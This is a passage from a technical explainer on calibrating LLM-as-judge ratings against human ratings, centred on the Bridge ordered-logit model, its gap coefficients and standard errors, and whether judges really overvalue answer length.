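With three levels, all answers must share a second threshold. Suppose the judge gives one answer probabilities of 0.20, 0.50 and 0.30 for the low, middle and high ratings. The 0.20 chance of a low rating requires Z^l = 1.386, and the 0.70 chance of a low or middle rating then requires a second threshold of 2.23. Another answer has probabilities of 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, which require Z^l = 0 and a second threshold of 2.20. A shared threshold of 2.2 reproduces both answers' probabilities to within 0.01. In general, the procedure minimises the sum of absolute differences between the judge's probabilities and the fitted ones.

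Some judgments don't fit this pattern. If the judge assigns probabilities of 0.45, 0.10 and 0.45, no latent score comes close to reproducing them. With thresholds of 0 and 2.2, one of the two best fits is Z^l = 0.2, which gives 0.45, 0.43 and 0.12. The other gives the same probabilities in reverse order. The model is even more restrictive on a five-level scale, because one number per answer has to account for four free probabilities.

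The ordered logit described the six judges in the study well. Maia Polo and colleagues report an average deviation of less than 0.04 per rating for every judge, on both BigGen Bench and Chatbot Arena. Despite the low average, the fit could be poor on a few answers where the judge was split between ratings.

A shortcut is to compute Z^l from the probability of the lowest rating alone, as −logit(P₀). This is exact if the model is right, but it works badly when the judge almost never gives the lowest rating. If the lowest of five ratings has a probability of 0.001 for one answer and 0.0001 for another, the latent scores are 6.9 and 9.2. After adding 0.01 to each probability and rescaling, the scores become 4.5 and 4.6, because the added constant now determines most of the result.

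When new answers arrive, the analyst can keep the thresholds and solve only for the new latent scores, but Maia Polo and colleagues recommend processing new and old answers together where possible.

### The regression on human ratings

With a single covariate, substituting for Z^h in the human model gives

P(human rating ≥ k) = σ(aZ^l + bX − αₖ), where a = 1/β and b = −γ/β

This is a standard ordered logit with two predictors, which both R's `polr` and the `OrderedModel` class in Python's statsmodels can fit. More covariates can be added as extra columns. The software returns a, b and the thresholds, and an analyst who only wants corrected scores doesn't need to convert them to β and γ.

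As an example, suppose people rate answers as satisfactory or not, and the judge gives an answer a 0.80 probability of being satisfactory. Its latent score is ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.386. Suppose also that β = 1.2, the human threshold is 0.4, and γ is −0.5 per standard deviation of length. The negative sign means that the judge values length less than people do. For an answer one standard deviation longer than average,

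Z^h = (1.386 + 0.5) / 1.2 = 1.57

and the predicted human probability is σ(1.57 − 0.4) = 0.76. The prediction depends on length as follows:

| Length of the answer | Judge's probability | Z^h | Predicted human probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation below average | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Average | 0.80 | 1.16 | 0.68 |
| 1 standard deviation above average | 0.80 | 1.57 | 0.76 |

The judge overrates the answers in all three rows, the short one most. Without a length term, the same β and threshold would give all three answers a probability of 0.68. That would correct the judge's average overrating but leave the long answer 8 points too low and the short one 10 points too high.

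Maia Polo and colleagues also define the partial effect of a covariate as the change in the predicted human probability per unit of the covariate at a fixed judge score. For a yes-or-no rating it is −(γ/β) × p × (1 − p). With −γ/β = 0.417 and p = 0.68, this is 0.417 × 0.68 × 0.32 = 0.09, or 9 percentage points per standard deviation of length, in line with the table. Partial effects are easier to explain to a user than γ, though they shrink as p approaches 0 or 1.

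### Why γ is unstable when the judge predicts little

Since γ is a ratio with a in the denominator, its standard error grows quickly as a approaches zero. If the estimates of a and b are uncorrelated, the standard error of γ is approximately

SE(γ) = (1/a) × √(SE(b)² + γ² × SE(a)²)

Take two judges with the same b of 0.25 and the same standard errors, 0.04 for a and 0.05 for b. They differ only in how well their scores predict human ratings:

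| | Strong judge | Weak judge |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| β | 1.25 | 10 |
| γ | −0.31 | −2.50 |
| Standard error of γ | 0.06 | 1.12 |
| γ divided by its standard error | −4.9 | −2.2 |
| b divided by its standard error | 5.0 | 5.0 |

Because b is the same in both columns, the covariate predicts human ratings equally well at a given judge score, but γ is eight times as large for the weak judge and its standard error is 17 times as large. A symmetric confidence interval for the weak judge's γ is also misleading. The weak judge's a could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.18, so with b held at 0.25, γ ranges from −12.5 to −1.4.

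γ is zero exactly when b is zero, so to find out whether a covariate matters at all, it is better to test b. For the weak judge, the p-value for γ is 0.025, while the one for b is below 0.000001. An equivalent approach is to fit the model with and without the covariate and compare the likelihoods, which gives the same answer whether the model is written in terms of b or γ. Bridge's published tests use γ and its standard error, so they may miss gaps for judges that predict human ratings poorly.

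### Token probabilities and repeated sampling

Token probabilities are cheaper than repeated sampling, but they rule out reasoning, which Maia Polo and colleagues say generally produces better judgments. They let the three open models reason and sampled about 50 ratings per item. They used token probabilities for the three GPT models because taking 50 samples for each of 5,000 pairs would have required 250,000 calls per judge, which was too expensive. The study's comparisons between GPT and open judges therefore also compare judging without reasoning to judging with it.

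Estimating a probability from samples adds noise. With 50 samples and a true probability of 0.72, the standard error is 0.06 on the probability scale and about 0.3 on the logit scale. A single sample changes the latent score most when the probability is near 0 or 1. For a yes-or-no rating smoothed with the constant of 0.01, going from 49 to 50 yes votes out of 50 raises the latent score from 3.5 to 4.6, while going from 25 to 26 raises it by only 0.08.

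Some judges also fail to return a usable rating. Maia Polo and colleagues kept only items for which every judge produced at least 25 valid ratings of up to 1,000 tokens, which removed as much as 10% of a dataset. If the removed items are the ones that are hard to judge, the fitted correction may not suit such items.

Some providers don't return token probabilities, particularly for models that reason before they answer. A covariate correction is still possible with such a judge:

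- Repeated sampling works with any judge that returns text, provided its ratings vary from one run to the next. If the judge always returns the same rating, sampling it 50 times gives no more information than asking once.
- An extension of Bridge uses the average rating instead of the separate probabilities. On a scale from 0 to K, it sets Z^l to the logit of the judge's average rating divided by K. An average of 3.2 on a 0–4 scale gives logit(0.80) = 1.386 again. With the parameters of the earlier example, the predicted human average is 4 × 0.76 = 3.1 for the longer answer and 4 × 0.58 = 2.3 for the shorter one. The analyst fits this version by nonlinear least squares. It also suits scales with many levels, such as 0–100, where estimating a probability for every level would take a huge number of samples.
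- The simplest option is to put the judge's plain rating into the ordered logit in place of Z^l. The coefficients are then per rating point instead of per logit and β loses its usual meaning, but the regression still adjusts for the covariates.

*Quantiles, Not Points* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) calibrates GPT-5, Kimi K3 and two smaller judges. Its method doesn't require token probabilities either, since it also accepts a set of repeated ratings or a single score.

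### Standard errors

The standard errors come from the curvature of the likelihood. If the fit gets much worse when a coefficient moves slightly away from its estimate, the data determine that coefficient well. Let V be the inverse of the observed information matrix, which is the matrix of negative second derivatives of the average log-likelihood. For n human ratings, the standard error of the j-th coefficient is √(Vⱼⱼ / n), and a 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

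The same matrix gives an interval for any prediction. In the worked example, the longer answer has a predicted human logit of 1.17. If its standard error is 0.15, the interval runs from 0.88 to 1.47, which corresponds to probabilities from 0.71 to 0.81. This interval covers the share of people who would find the answer satisfactory, not one person's verdict, which is much harder to predict.

A model with many covariates will produce some significant coefficients by chance. Maia Polo and colleagues adjust for this with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false discoveries even when the tests are correlated. With 31 covariates and a limit of 10%, a covariate that stands out alone needs a p-value below

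0.10 / (31 × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/31)) = 0.0008

The weak judge's γ in the example above, with a p-value of 0.025, would fail this test. Its b would pass easily.

These formulas treat the judge's latent scores as known, which is correct for token probabilities. For sampled judges, the theorem behind the formulas requires the number of samples per item to grow faster than the number of items, so in practice there should be far more samples per item than items. The study had far fewer, with about 50 samples per item for up to 2,780 answers on BigGen Bench and 5,000 pairs from Chatbot Arena. A more general version of the theorem allows a fixed ratio of items to samples per item and adds a variance term proportional to that ratio, which would be about 56 for BigGen Bench and 100 for Chatbot Arena. The standard formula omits this term, so the published standard errors for Llama-3.1-8B, Selene-1-Mini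 and Prometheus-v2 may be too small.

Sampling noise can also bias the coefficients. Suppose people and the judge treat length the same way, so γ is 0. The judge's latent scores rise by 0.5 for each standard deviation of length and otherwise vary with a variance of 1. With five samples per answer, the noise in the latent scores also has a variance of roughly 1, and the regression gives the judge's score only half the correct weight. Since longer answers tend to have higher true scores, the regression uses length to make up for some of the missing weight. The estimate of γ is then near −0.5, which wrongly suggests that the judge undervalues length. With 50 samples, the noise variance is about 0.1 and the estimate is near −0.05, which is small enough to ignore for most purposes.

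A simple check is to refit the model on half of the samples. The bias is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so if the estimate is −0.10 with 25 samples and −0.05 with 50, the extrapolated estimate for unlimited samples is 2 × (−0.05) − (−0.10) = 0.

Giving a noisy judge score less weight is appropriate for predicting human ratings, but only if the correction is applied to scores as noisy as those used to fit it. An analyst who fits the correction with 50 judge samples per answer and then applies it to single judge ratings will give the judge's score too much weight.

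The theory also assumes independent observations. BigGen Bench has four answers to each instruction, and an unclear instruction may affect the ratings of all four. A bootstrap can account for this dependence by resampling instructions with all their answers and refitting the model each time. If the judge's ratings are sampled, the bootstrap should also redraw each answer's ratings.

### Planting a known bias

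When Maia Polo and colleagues planted a bias in GPT-4o-mini by subtracting a formatting feature from its latent scores, the feature's gap coefficient had to fall by exactly 1, because for any a and b

aZ^l + bX = a(Z^l − X) + (a + b)X

The altered scores therefore give the same predictions as before if the slope on X changes from b to a + b. This lowers γ by exactly 1, from −b/a to −(a + b)/a. The standard errors can't change either, and they are identical in every row of the published results. The same shift would appear if the human ratings were random numbers.

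The coefficients estimated before any bias was planted are a little more informative. The same model supplied both sets of ratings, so all gaps should be zero, and the three estimates are within 1.3 standard errors of zero.

These are the estimated gap coefficients from the experiment that planted the bias through the prompt, with standard errors in brackets:

| Feature the judge was told to penalise | Bold and italic text | Headers | Lists |
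|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.26 (0.21) | −0.36 (0.35) | −0.17 (0.16) |
| Bold and italic text | −1.99 (0.29) | 0.47 (0.49) | −1.58 (0.23) |
| Headers | −0.07 (0.43) | −1.01 (0.71) | −3.06 (0.35) |
| Lists | −0.17 (0.32) | −0.23 (0.54) | −5.66 (0.26) |

Each instruction lowered the coefficient of the feature it named, but the first two also lowered the list coefficient. The instruction about headers changed the list coefficient by 2.9 and the header coefficient by only 0.7, which is less than its standard error, so a reader of that row alone would wrongly infer that the instruction was about lists.

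Paired rendering could show whether the judge started penalising lists in general or the regression failed to separate the effect of headers from that of lists. The judge would rate the same answers with and without headers, under the same instruction, and the difference in scores would measure its penalty for headers.

### Simpler calibrators

With yes-or-no ratings and no covariates, Bridge is the same as Platt scaling, a method from 1999 that fits a logistic regression of the true label on a classifier's score. Adding covariates to that regression gives the full binary Bridge model. An analyst with satisfied-or-not labels can therefore fit the model with standard logistic regression software, using the judge's logit and the covariates as predictors.

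For ratings with more levels, Maia Polo and colleagues compared the ordered model with a multinomial version of Bridge and a multinomial logistic regression on the judge's raw probabilities. Multinomial Bridge ignores the order of the ratings and gives each level above the lowest its own intercept, β and γ. On a five-level scale without covariates, the ordered model has five parameters, multinomial Bridge has eight, and the regression has about 20. With 31 covariates, the ordered model has 36 and multinomial Bridge has 132. The ordered model is the better default unless labels are plentiful or the ratings have no natural order.

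An analyst could also skip the regression and put the human-rated examples into the judge's prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o-mini and up to 80 examples, and it helped only slightly.

Other calibrators need only the judge's plain score. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing function of the score that best fits the human ratings, without otherwise restricting its shape. Suppose answers with judge scores of 1 to 5 have average human ratings of 1.5, 2.4, 2.2, 3.6 and 4.1. The average for a score of 2 is higher than the average for a score of 3, so isotonic regression replaces both with their mean, which is 2.3 if the two groups are the same size, and leaves the other averages unchanged.

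*Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026) used isotonic regression to map the scores of a panel of LLM judges onto 330 scores from expert panels. The judges had been stricter than the experts, and calibration removed the average difference. It also reduced the variation between the best and worst models from 29% to 13%. Some of this narrowing is normal for a regression, because when a judge's score predicts the expert score imperfectly, the best prediction lies closer to the average.

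Quantile matching, the method that Subasic and colleagues adapted, aligns the two distributions of ratings instead. It replaces a judge's score with the human rating at the same percentile:

g(j) = F_H⁻¹(F_J(j))

Here F_J(j) is the share of judge scores at or below j, and F_H⁻¹ is the human rating at that percentile. Suppose the judge gives 10% threes, 40% fours and 50% fives, while people give 20% twos, 30% threes, 30% fours and 20% fives. A four from the judge is at the 50th percentile, where the human rating is three, so four becomes three. Likewise, three becomes two and five stays five.

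The formula uses only the two distributions, not which human rating belongs to which judge score. It can therefore make the distribution of a judge's scores resemble that of human ratings even if the scores are unrelated to what people think of each answer. Subasic and colleagues guard against this by also measuring the error on individual answers.

A comparison of 17 calibration methods on five datasets with human ratings found that 14 were significantly better than the raw judge. But calibration did not improve the order of the answers. The median Spearman correlation with human ratings was 0.494 both before and after. This is unavoidable when the calibration is a non-decreasing function of the score, because answers with equal scores stay equal and no answer can overtake another. Such methods can correct a judge that is too generous or uses too narrow a range, but they can't correct a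 length bias, because that requires treating two answers with the same score differently.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) extends isotonic regression with a two-stage method that predicts the trusted label from both the judge's score and covariates such as response length. The method doesn't need token probabilities, so it can be used with judges that don't provide them. The paper's benchmark used GPT-5's ratings as the trusted labels, so it measures how well the method reproduces a stronger model's scores, and that model may share some of the judge's biases.

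### Modelling both raters together

Bridge uses the judge's score to predict the human rating. Another approach treats both as outcomes of one model. *Skewed Score* (2025) does this with Bayesian generalised linear models, the family that includes logistic and ordered regression. A simple model of this kind is

latent score = quality of the answer + J × (leniency + γ × length)

where J is 1 for a rating by the judge and 0 for a rating by a person. If both have rated the same answers, the quality term cancels when we compare them, and the differences between their ratings identify γ.

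This model estimates γ directly, not as a ratio, so the estimate doesn't become unstable when the judge's score is a poor predictor. However, the model assumes that the judge and people respond equally strongly to quality, which corresponds to β = 1 in Bridge. An analyst can relax this assumption by giving the judge its own slope on quality, but then the problem of estimating that slope returns.

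*LLM judges on trial*, a plain-language account from the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that the same framework handles pass-or-fail results, ordered ratings and counts, such as the number of mistakes in an answer. The Bayesian fit returns a distribution of plausible values for each coefficient, which is useful when there are few labels. The HiBayes software package implements the models in *Skewed Score*, which demonstrates them on simulated data only.

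### Fitting with few labels

With very few labels, an ordered or logistic regression may have no finite solution. If people approved of all 12 answers with a judge score above 1 and none of the 8 below it, a steeper slope always fits better, so the estimate of the slope *a* grows without limit. *DIAL* (2026), which combines a panel of LLM judges with human comparisons, reports that a model fitted to the human comparisons alone often had this problem when there were few of them.

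A penalty or a prior solves it, but it matters what the coefficients are shrunk toward. Standard software shrinks every slope toward zero, so with few labels the correction ignores the judge and predicts the average human rating for everything. Shrinking a toward 1 and b toward 0 is usually more sensible, because the correction then starts from the judge's score and departs from it only as far as the labels justify. One version of *DIAL* similarly anchors the human estimates to the consensus of the judges, and it did well with few human labels and all 21 judges. With only a small number of verdicts from a five-judge panel, the consensus became noisy and the anchored version got worse. An adaptive version, which also uses the human comparisons to update the consensus, stayed competitive.

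Using several judges as predictors requires more labels. The most flexible calibrator is a table with a separate prediction for every combination of verdicts, but three judges with five possible ratings each can produce 125 combinations, most of which would have few labels or none. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) found that on current benchmarks, simpler methods that reduce the panel to a single score or weight the judges by reliability often captured most of the useful information. Full tables were worthwhile only in controlled tests where the judges' verdicts interacted and there were enough labels to fill the cells.

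## What the fitted coefficients do and do not show

The Bridge model's gap coefficient γ is negative when the judge values a feature less than people do and positive when it values the feature more. In the published estimates, every judge undervalues length, which contradicts the usual view that LLM judges favor long answers. However, a judge that simply makes many errors can produce the same coefficients.

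### The estimates on two datasets

Maia Polo and colleagues fitted the model to 2,780 ratings from BigGen Bench and 5,000 votes from Chatbot Arena. The BigGen ratings have five levels and cover four models' answers to each of 695 instructions. The Arena votes come from a random sample of single-turn conversations, with ties as the middle level. The table gives the main results for the study's six judges and for AlpacaEval's judge, GPT-4 Turbo, which the researchers added as a check. Covariates are measured in standard deviations.

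| Judge | Length, BigGen Bench | Length, Arena | Creativity, Arena | Bold text, Arena |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | −0.39 | −0.54 | −0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.43 | −1.02 | −0.64 | 0.50 |
| Selene-1-Mini | −0.44 | −1.17 | −0.78 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −0.49 | −0.90 | −0.55 | 0.38 |
| Prometheus-v2 | −0.74 | −1.20 | −0.77 | 0.62 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.78 | −1.61 | −1.10 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | −0.83 | −2.05 | −1.27 | 0.74 |

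All 28 coefficients fitted on Arena votes are significant after adjustment for multiple tests, but only the result for length also appears on BigGen Bench. There, the coefficients for creativity lie between 0.02 and 0.09 and those for bold text between −0.08 and 0.01, and none is significant after adjustment. A bias correction for bold text fitted on Arena votes would therefore make little sense for rubric-based ratings.

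"Creativity" here combines GPT-4o-mini's ratings of creativity and engagement. Maia Polo and colleagues find its negative coefficients intuitive, because many Arena visitors come to play with the models, while nobody told the judges to value creativity. The point about instructions is true only of the GPT judges. The prompt for the three open judges asked them to consider creativity and novelty when needed, and their coefficients are still clearly negative.

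### One coefficient among many

Each coefficient compares answers that differ in one covariate and match in all the others. This matters most when several covariates measure nearly the same thing, as the sentiment scores do. For GPT-4.1-nano on BigGen Bench, three of them have significant coefficients:

- VADER's proportion of positive text: −0.31
- VADER's compound score: 0.27
- GPT-4o-mini's rating of the tone: 0.24

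Maia Polo and colleagues take the first gap as a sign that people value engaging answers more than judges do, but the other two gaps would support the opposite conclusion. If an answer is one standard deviation higher on all three measures, the gaps add up to 0.20, so the judge slightly overvalues it. If it is one standard deviation higher on the first measure and half a standard deviation higher on the other two, the total is −0.06, so the judge slightly undervalues it.

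The coefficient of −0.31 applies to answers with more positive text but the same length, compound score and tone rating. Such an answer either contains extra negative words that balance the extra positive ones, or has a compound score already so close to the maximum of 1 that more positive words barely change it. The coefficient therefore does not measure the effect of cheerfulness in the usual sense.

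To find out whether a judge overvalues a positive tone in general, an analyst can keep only one of the three tone measures, average them, or keep all three and test them as a group by comparing the fit with and without them. The standard error of the sum of the three coefficients can't be calculated from their separate standard errors alone, because it also depends on how the estimates vary together.

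### Significance and sample size

Many of the study's findings are no longer significant after correction for multiple tests. For GPT-4.1-nano on BigGen Bench, 16 of the 31 coefficients have p-values below 0.10 before the correction, and eight remain significant after it. If all the gaps were zero, about three would fall below 0.10 by chance. The correction, the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, compares the smallest p-value with 0.0008, the second smallest with twice that, and so on, so the eighth has to be below 0.0064.

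A coefficient may be large even if it is not statistically significant. The coefficient for characters per word is 0.25 for GPT-4.1-nano, which is not significant, and 0.20 for Selene-1-Mini, which is. The GPT-4.1-nano estimate is less precise, so the difference in significance does not show that only Selene-1-Mini favours long words.

Maia Polo and colleagues also refitted the model on random subsets of the data to see how many labels such findings require. They counted any uncorrected p-value below 0.10 as a finding and treated the results from the full data as the truth.

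| Share of the data | BigGen: full-data findings recovered | BigGen: findings confirmed by full data | Arena: full-data findings recovered | Arena: findings confirmed by full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 67% | 8% | 33% |
| 25% | 23% | 63% | 38% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% | 90% | 46% | 61% |
| 75% | 79% | 90% | 69% | 93% |

Ten percent of the data is about 280 ratings on BigGen Bench and 500 votes on Chatbot Arena, which is more than many projects can afford. With a tenth of the labels, standard errors are about 3.2 times as large (√10). A gap that is three standard errors from zero in the full data is then 0.95 standard errors away, and has about a 25% chance of reaching p < 0.10. So the judge may well have a gap even when a few hundred labels show no significant one.

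Maia Polo and colleagues describe the method as quite robust, partly because its accuracy is high. On Chatbot Arena, 10% of the data gave the same answer as the full data for 75% of the coefficients. But only about 23% of the coefficients were significant in the full data, so declaring every gap to be zero would have matched the full data about 77% of the time. The table's agreement rates are also somewhat inflated, because each subset is part of the full dataset it is compared with, and a fresh sample would agree less often.

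Low power also affects the comparison of technical and non-technical questions. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest that judges and people differ mainly on subjective content, because no gap on the technical questions was significant after correction. But the estimates are similar in the two groups. For GPT-4.1, the length coefficient is −0.60 on technical questions and −0.55 on the rest, and the bold text coefficient is 0.28 and 0.24. The coherence coefficient differs more, at −0.55 and −0.03. Comparing which coefficients are significant in each group does not test such differences directly, but an interaction term would.

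### Do judges reward length more than people do?

Researchers largely agree that LLM judges give longer answers higher scores. For example, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, among answers to the same medical question ranked by the same judge, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. This doesn't show whether the longer answers were better. Researchers disagree about whether judges reward length more than people do. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) still presents this as an established finding, citing work from 2023, but Bridge's estimates suggest that judges reward length less than people do.

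The coefficients conflict partly because they measure different things. The length term in AlpacaEval measures how a judge's verdict changes with length, while Bridge's γ measures how that effect differs between the judge and people. A judge that rewards length, but less than people do, has a length bias by AlpacaEval's measure and a negative γ in Bridge.

Dubois and colleagues found that removing the length effect brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to that of Arena voters. If the judge already rewarded length less than voters did, removing the rest of the effect should have moved the rankings apart. The choice of judge can't explain this discrepancy, since GPT-4 Turbo has a γ of −0.90 on Arena votes, with a prompt adapted from AlpacaEval's. The prompt may matter for the three open judges, because it described a good answer as concise and not verbose.

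Maia Polo and colleagues attribute the conflict to the level of analysis. AlpacaEval compares models' average scores, while Bridge compares single answers. The two can differ if the judge gives more credit than people do for a model's habitual padding, but less credit for the extra length that a question needs.

Suppose the judge overvalues a unit of length by 0.5 when it comes from differences between models, and undervalues it by 0.5 when it comes from differences within a model. If 20% of the variance in length is between models, a regression on all the answers gives

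0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × (−0.5) = −0.3

Correcting single answers upward for length could improve the average prediction even when a ranking of models needs the opposite correction. Maia Polo and colleagues consider single answers the more reliable basis for conclusions about bias. Single answers are the right basis for predicting an answer's rating, but not necessarily for ranking models. An analyst can check whether the two corrections differ by entering each model's average length and the answer's deviation from that average as separate covariates. Bridge's published results don't separate the two.

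Dekoninck and colleagues fitted their Polyrating model both to Arena votes and to an LLM judge's verdicts on WildBench, another chatbot benchmark. The table shows the average number of rating points that each covariate adds to or subtracts from a model's rating in a comparison. For scale, the models ranked first and tenth in the Arena were 50 points apart.

| Covariate | Human voters | LLM judge |
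|---|---|---|
| Length | 41 | 48 |
| Position | 3 | 38 |
| Readability | 11 | −4 |
| Positive sentiment | 8 | 0.4 |
| Repetition | −5 | 9 |
| Formality | −15 | −4 |

For the same ratio of lengths, the judge rewarded the longer answer almost twice as much as voters did. A tenfold increase in length gains 252 points with the judge and 131 with voters. The two figures for length look similar because they also depend on how much the answers differ in length. The figures in the table imply that one answer was typically about twice as long as the other in the Arena data, but only about 1.6 times as long on WildBench.

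That is the best support here for the usual view, but the datasets differed in their questions and competing models. A judge that decides more consistently than voters also gets larger coefficients for every covariate. Consistency can't be the whole explanation, since the judge's coefficients for sentiment and formality are smaller than the voters'. Without ratings of the same answers by both the judge and the voters, the difference in length effects could still come from the data.

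Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, had both. Nine models answered 596 prompts and then acted as judges of all 5,364 answers, on six criteria such as completeness and conciseness. Three trained raters scored the same answers. The study was mainly about self-bias, the tendency of a judge to overrate its own answers, and it found this in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. The regression predicts a judge's score from the average human score and from whether the judge wrote the answer:

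judge's score = constant + β × human score + self-bias + other terms

Spiliopoulou and colleagues then added length to their analysis. The judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores. In these data, judges and people seem to have rewarded length about equally. However, the judges' average scores for most models were between 0.90 and the maximum of 1.00, so a difference between judges and people would be hard to detect.

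The gap also varies by judge. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark for judges, found that GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did and Llama-3.3-70B by 9.9 points more. Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini favoured them by about 2 points less than people did. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer response 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

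GPT-4o-mini overvalues length in *PRIMEAPE* and undervalues it in Bridge, although both papers compare the judge with human ratings of individual answers. The papers use different languages and tasks, but they also calculate the bias differently. *PRIMEAPE* compares the judge's overall preference for longer responses with people's, while Bridge tests whether length still predicts the human rating once the judge's score is known. These two calculations give different results even for an unbiased judge, if it makes errors.

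### How errors can look like a bias against length

None of these papers works through the effect of such errors on γ. The derivation below is not taken from them, but it needs only ordinary regression algebra. Suppose people value length X and something else, U, equally, and that the judge agrees with them apart from an error ε that has nothing to do with length:

Z^h = X + U

Z^l = Z^h + ε

X, U and ε are independent, each with variance 1. This judge has no length bias, so β should be 1 and γ should be 0.

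Bridge predicts Z^h from Z^l and X. Since X is known, the only uncertain part of Z^h is U. Subtracting X from the judge's score leaves U + ε, which is half signal and half error, so the best estimate of U is half of it:

Z^h ≈ X + 0.5 × (Z^l − X) = 0.5 Z^l + 0.5 X

With a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, the formulas give β = 1/a = 2 and γ = −b/a = −1. The judge appears to undervalue length by a full logit per standard deviation. If the error has variance v, then a = 1/(1 + v), b = v/(1 + v) and γ = −v:

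| Variance of the judge's error | a | b | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2 | −1 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 4 | −3 |

An ordered logit shrinks a and b slightly, by about 8% when v is 1, but this hardly affects γ because γ is their ratio.

Sampling noise causes the same distortion, but more samples reduce it. The error here persists across samples, as when a judge misreads a particular answer the same way every time, and exact token probabilities don't remove it. Every real judge makes errors like this, and Bridge's equation has no term for them.

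The predictions remain sound. The judge's score alone explains 67% of the variance in Z^h, and adding length raises this to 75%. Length helps because it provides information about human preferences, which the judge's score measures only imprecisely. Raising the scores of longer answers therefore improves predictions of human ratings, even though the judge isn't biased against longer answers.

The simulation by Maia Polo and colleagues couldn't have revealed this problem. It tests what happens when a squared term distorts the judge's score, but the judge makes no random errors, and the covariates are independent of the human score. Because of that independence, γ would stay unbiased even if the simulation included random errors, since X would carry no information about Z^h that could make up for them. A more realistic test needs both random judge errors and human scores that depend on the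 covariates.

In the same simulation, the estimate of β was much less robust than the estimate of γ. The true value of β was 1, and the average error was 0.27 with a weight of 0.5 on the squared term and 0.96 with a weight of 1. Maia Polo and colleagues consider β less interesting, but the correction and the partial effect of a covariate both depend on γ/β.

Errors make a judge appear to undervalue whatever people reward and overvalue whatever they penalise. This could account for some or all of the negative coefficients for length and creativity, but it is less likely to explain the positive coefficients for bold text on Chatbot Arena. Voters' coefficient for bold text was slightly positive in the original style-control regression, so errors alone should give a γ near or below zero, but all seven judges have a positive γ. The comparison is rough because that regression had only four covariates.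 Even so, the finding that judges overvalue bold text in the Arena seems safer than the finding that they undervalue length.

*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou et al.) has the opposite weakness, because its regression predicts the judge's score from human scores that contain errors. If each rater's error has a variance of 1, the average of three raters has an error variance of 1/3. The regression then gives the judge from the example a coefficient of 0.75 for the human score and 0.25 for length, so the judge appears to overvalue length. Bridge and *Play Favorites* err in opposite directions, so the true gap may well lie between their estimates, close to zero. That is only a guess, because the two studies used different answers and judges.

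A third approach subtracts the human score from the judge's and regresses the difference on length. In the example the difference is ε, so the regression correctly shows no bias. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) demonstrates this approach on simulated ratings of language learners' requests. The slope of 0.23 points per standard deviation of length revealed a built-in bias that the study's reliability statistics did not detect. In *DeepRepoQA* (2026), which presents an agent-based method for answering questions about code repositories, the difference between LLM and human scores also rose with length, with a correlation of 0.18.

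This approach assumes that the judge and people use the same scale. If the judge's scores are 1.5 times as spread out as people's and longer answers are better, the difference between the two sets of scores rises with length even if the judge has no length bias. The judges in *DeepRepoQA* were 4.85 points harsher than people on short answers but only 1.16 points harsher on medium ones. They may have favoured length, or they may have been harsher on weak answers, many of which were short.

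### Comparing one judge with another

On Chatbot Arena, GPT-4.1-nano's coefficients for length, creativity and bold text are 3.8, 4.0 and 3.0 times those of GPT-4.1. When all of a judge's coefficients are larger by a similar factor, the likely reason is β, so the larger length coefficient doesn't necessarily mean a larger length bias. If β were 1 for GPT-4.1 and 3.8 for GPT-4.1-nano, −γ/β for length would be 0.54 for both judges, and length would improve the prediction of human votes equally. The published coefficient tables omit β, so readers can't make this adjustment themselves.

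Dividing by β puts the gaps of different judges on the scale of the human score, which is the right scale for comparing corrections, but the rescaled gaps still don't measure bias. In the table of error variances, b = −γ/β ranges from 0 to 0.75, although none of the judges is biased.

Maia Polo and colleagues also observe that the judges have similar patterns of gaps, and suggest that similar training gave the judges common biases. But the seven regressions for each dataset use the same human ratings and covariates, so the agreement between judges is weaker evidence than seven separate studies would be. For example, if long answers happened to do unusually well in this sample of votes, all seven length coefficients would become more negative.

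### What would happen if someone edited the answer

Even a precise γ wouldn't predict the effect of an edit. Selene-1-Mini has a γ of 0.66 for bold text. If β is 1.2, each extra standard deviation of bold text lowers the predicted human score by 0.66 / 1.2 = 0.55, for answers to which the judge gives the same score. But adding bold text to an answer would probably change the judge's score too. If it rose by 0.8, the predicted human score would change by

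(0.8 − 0.66) / 1.2 = 0.12

The model would then predict a slightly better human rating after the edit, not a worse one.

This calculation still treats γ as causal, although γ describes only an association. Some models use far more bold text than others. If a model that uses a lot of bold text also invents facts, and voters notice this more often than the judge does, bold text gets a positive γ even if neither voters nor the judge care about formatting. Spiliopoulou and colleagues describe a similar risk in their study, where a judge that likes long answers but writes short ones could overrate its own work without the regression detecting it.

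A correction for bold text can help predict human ratings as long as bold text and the gap between judge and human ratings continue to go together, whatever the reason. But they may go together because a model in the data both used a lot of bold text and invented facts. The correction would then mark down a new model that uses a lot of bold text without inventing facts. Adding an indicator for each model to the regression shows whether the coefficient depends on such differences between models. Paired rendering, in which people and the judge compare the same answer with and without the formatting, measures the effect of the formatting itself.

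## Testing whether the correction helps before using it

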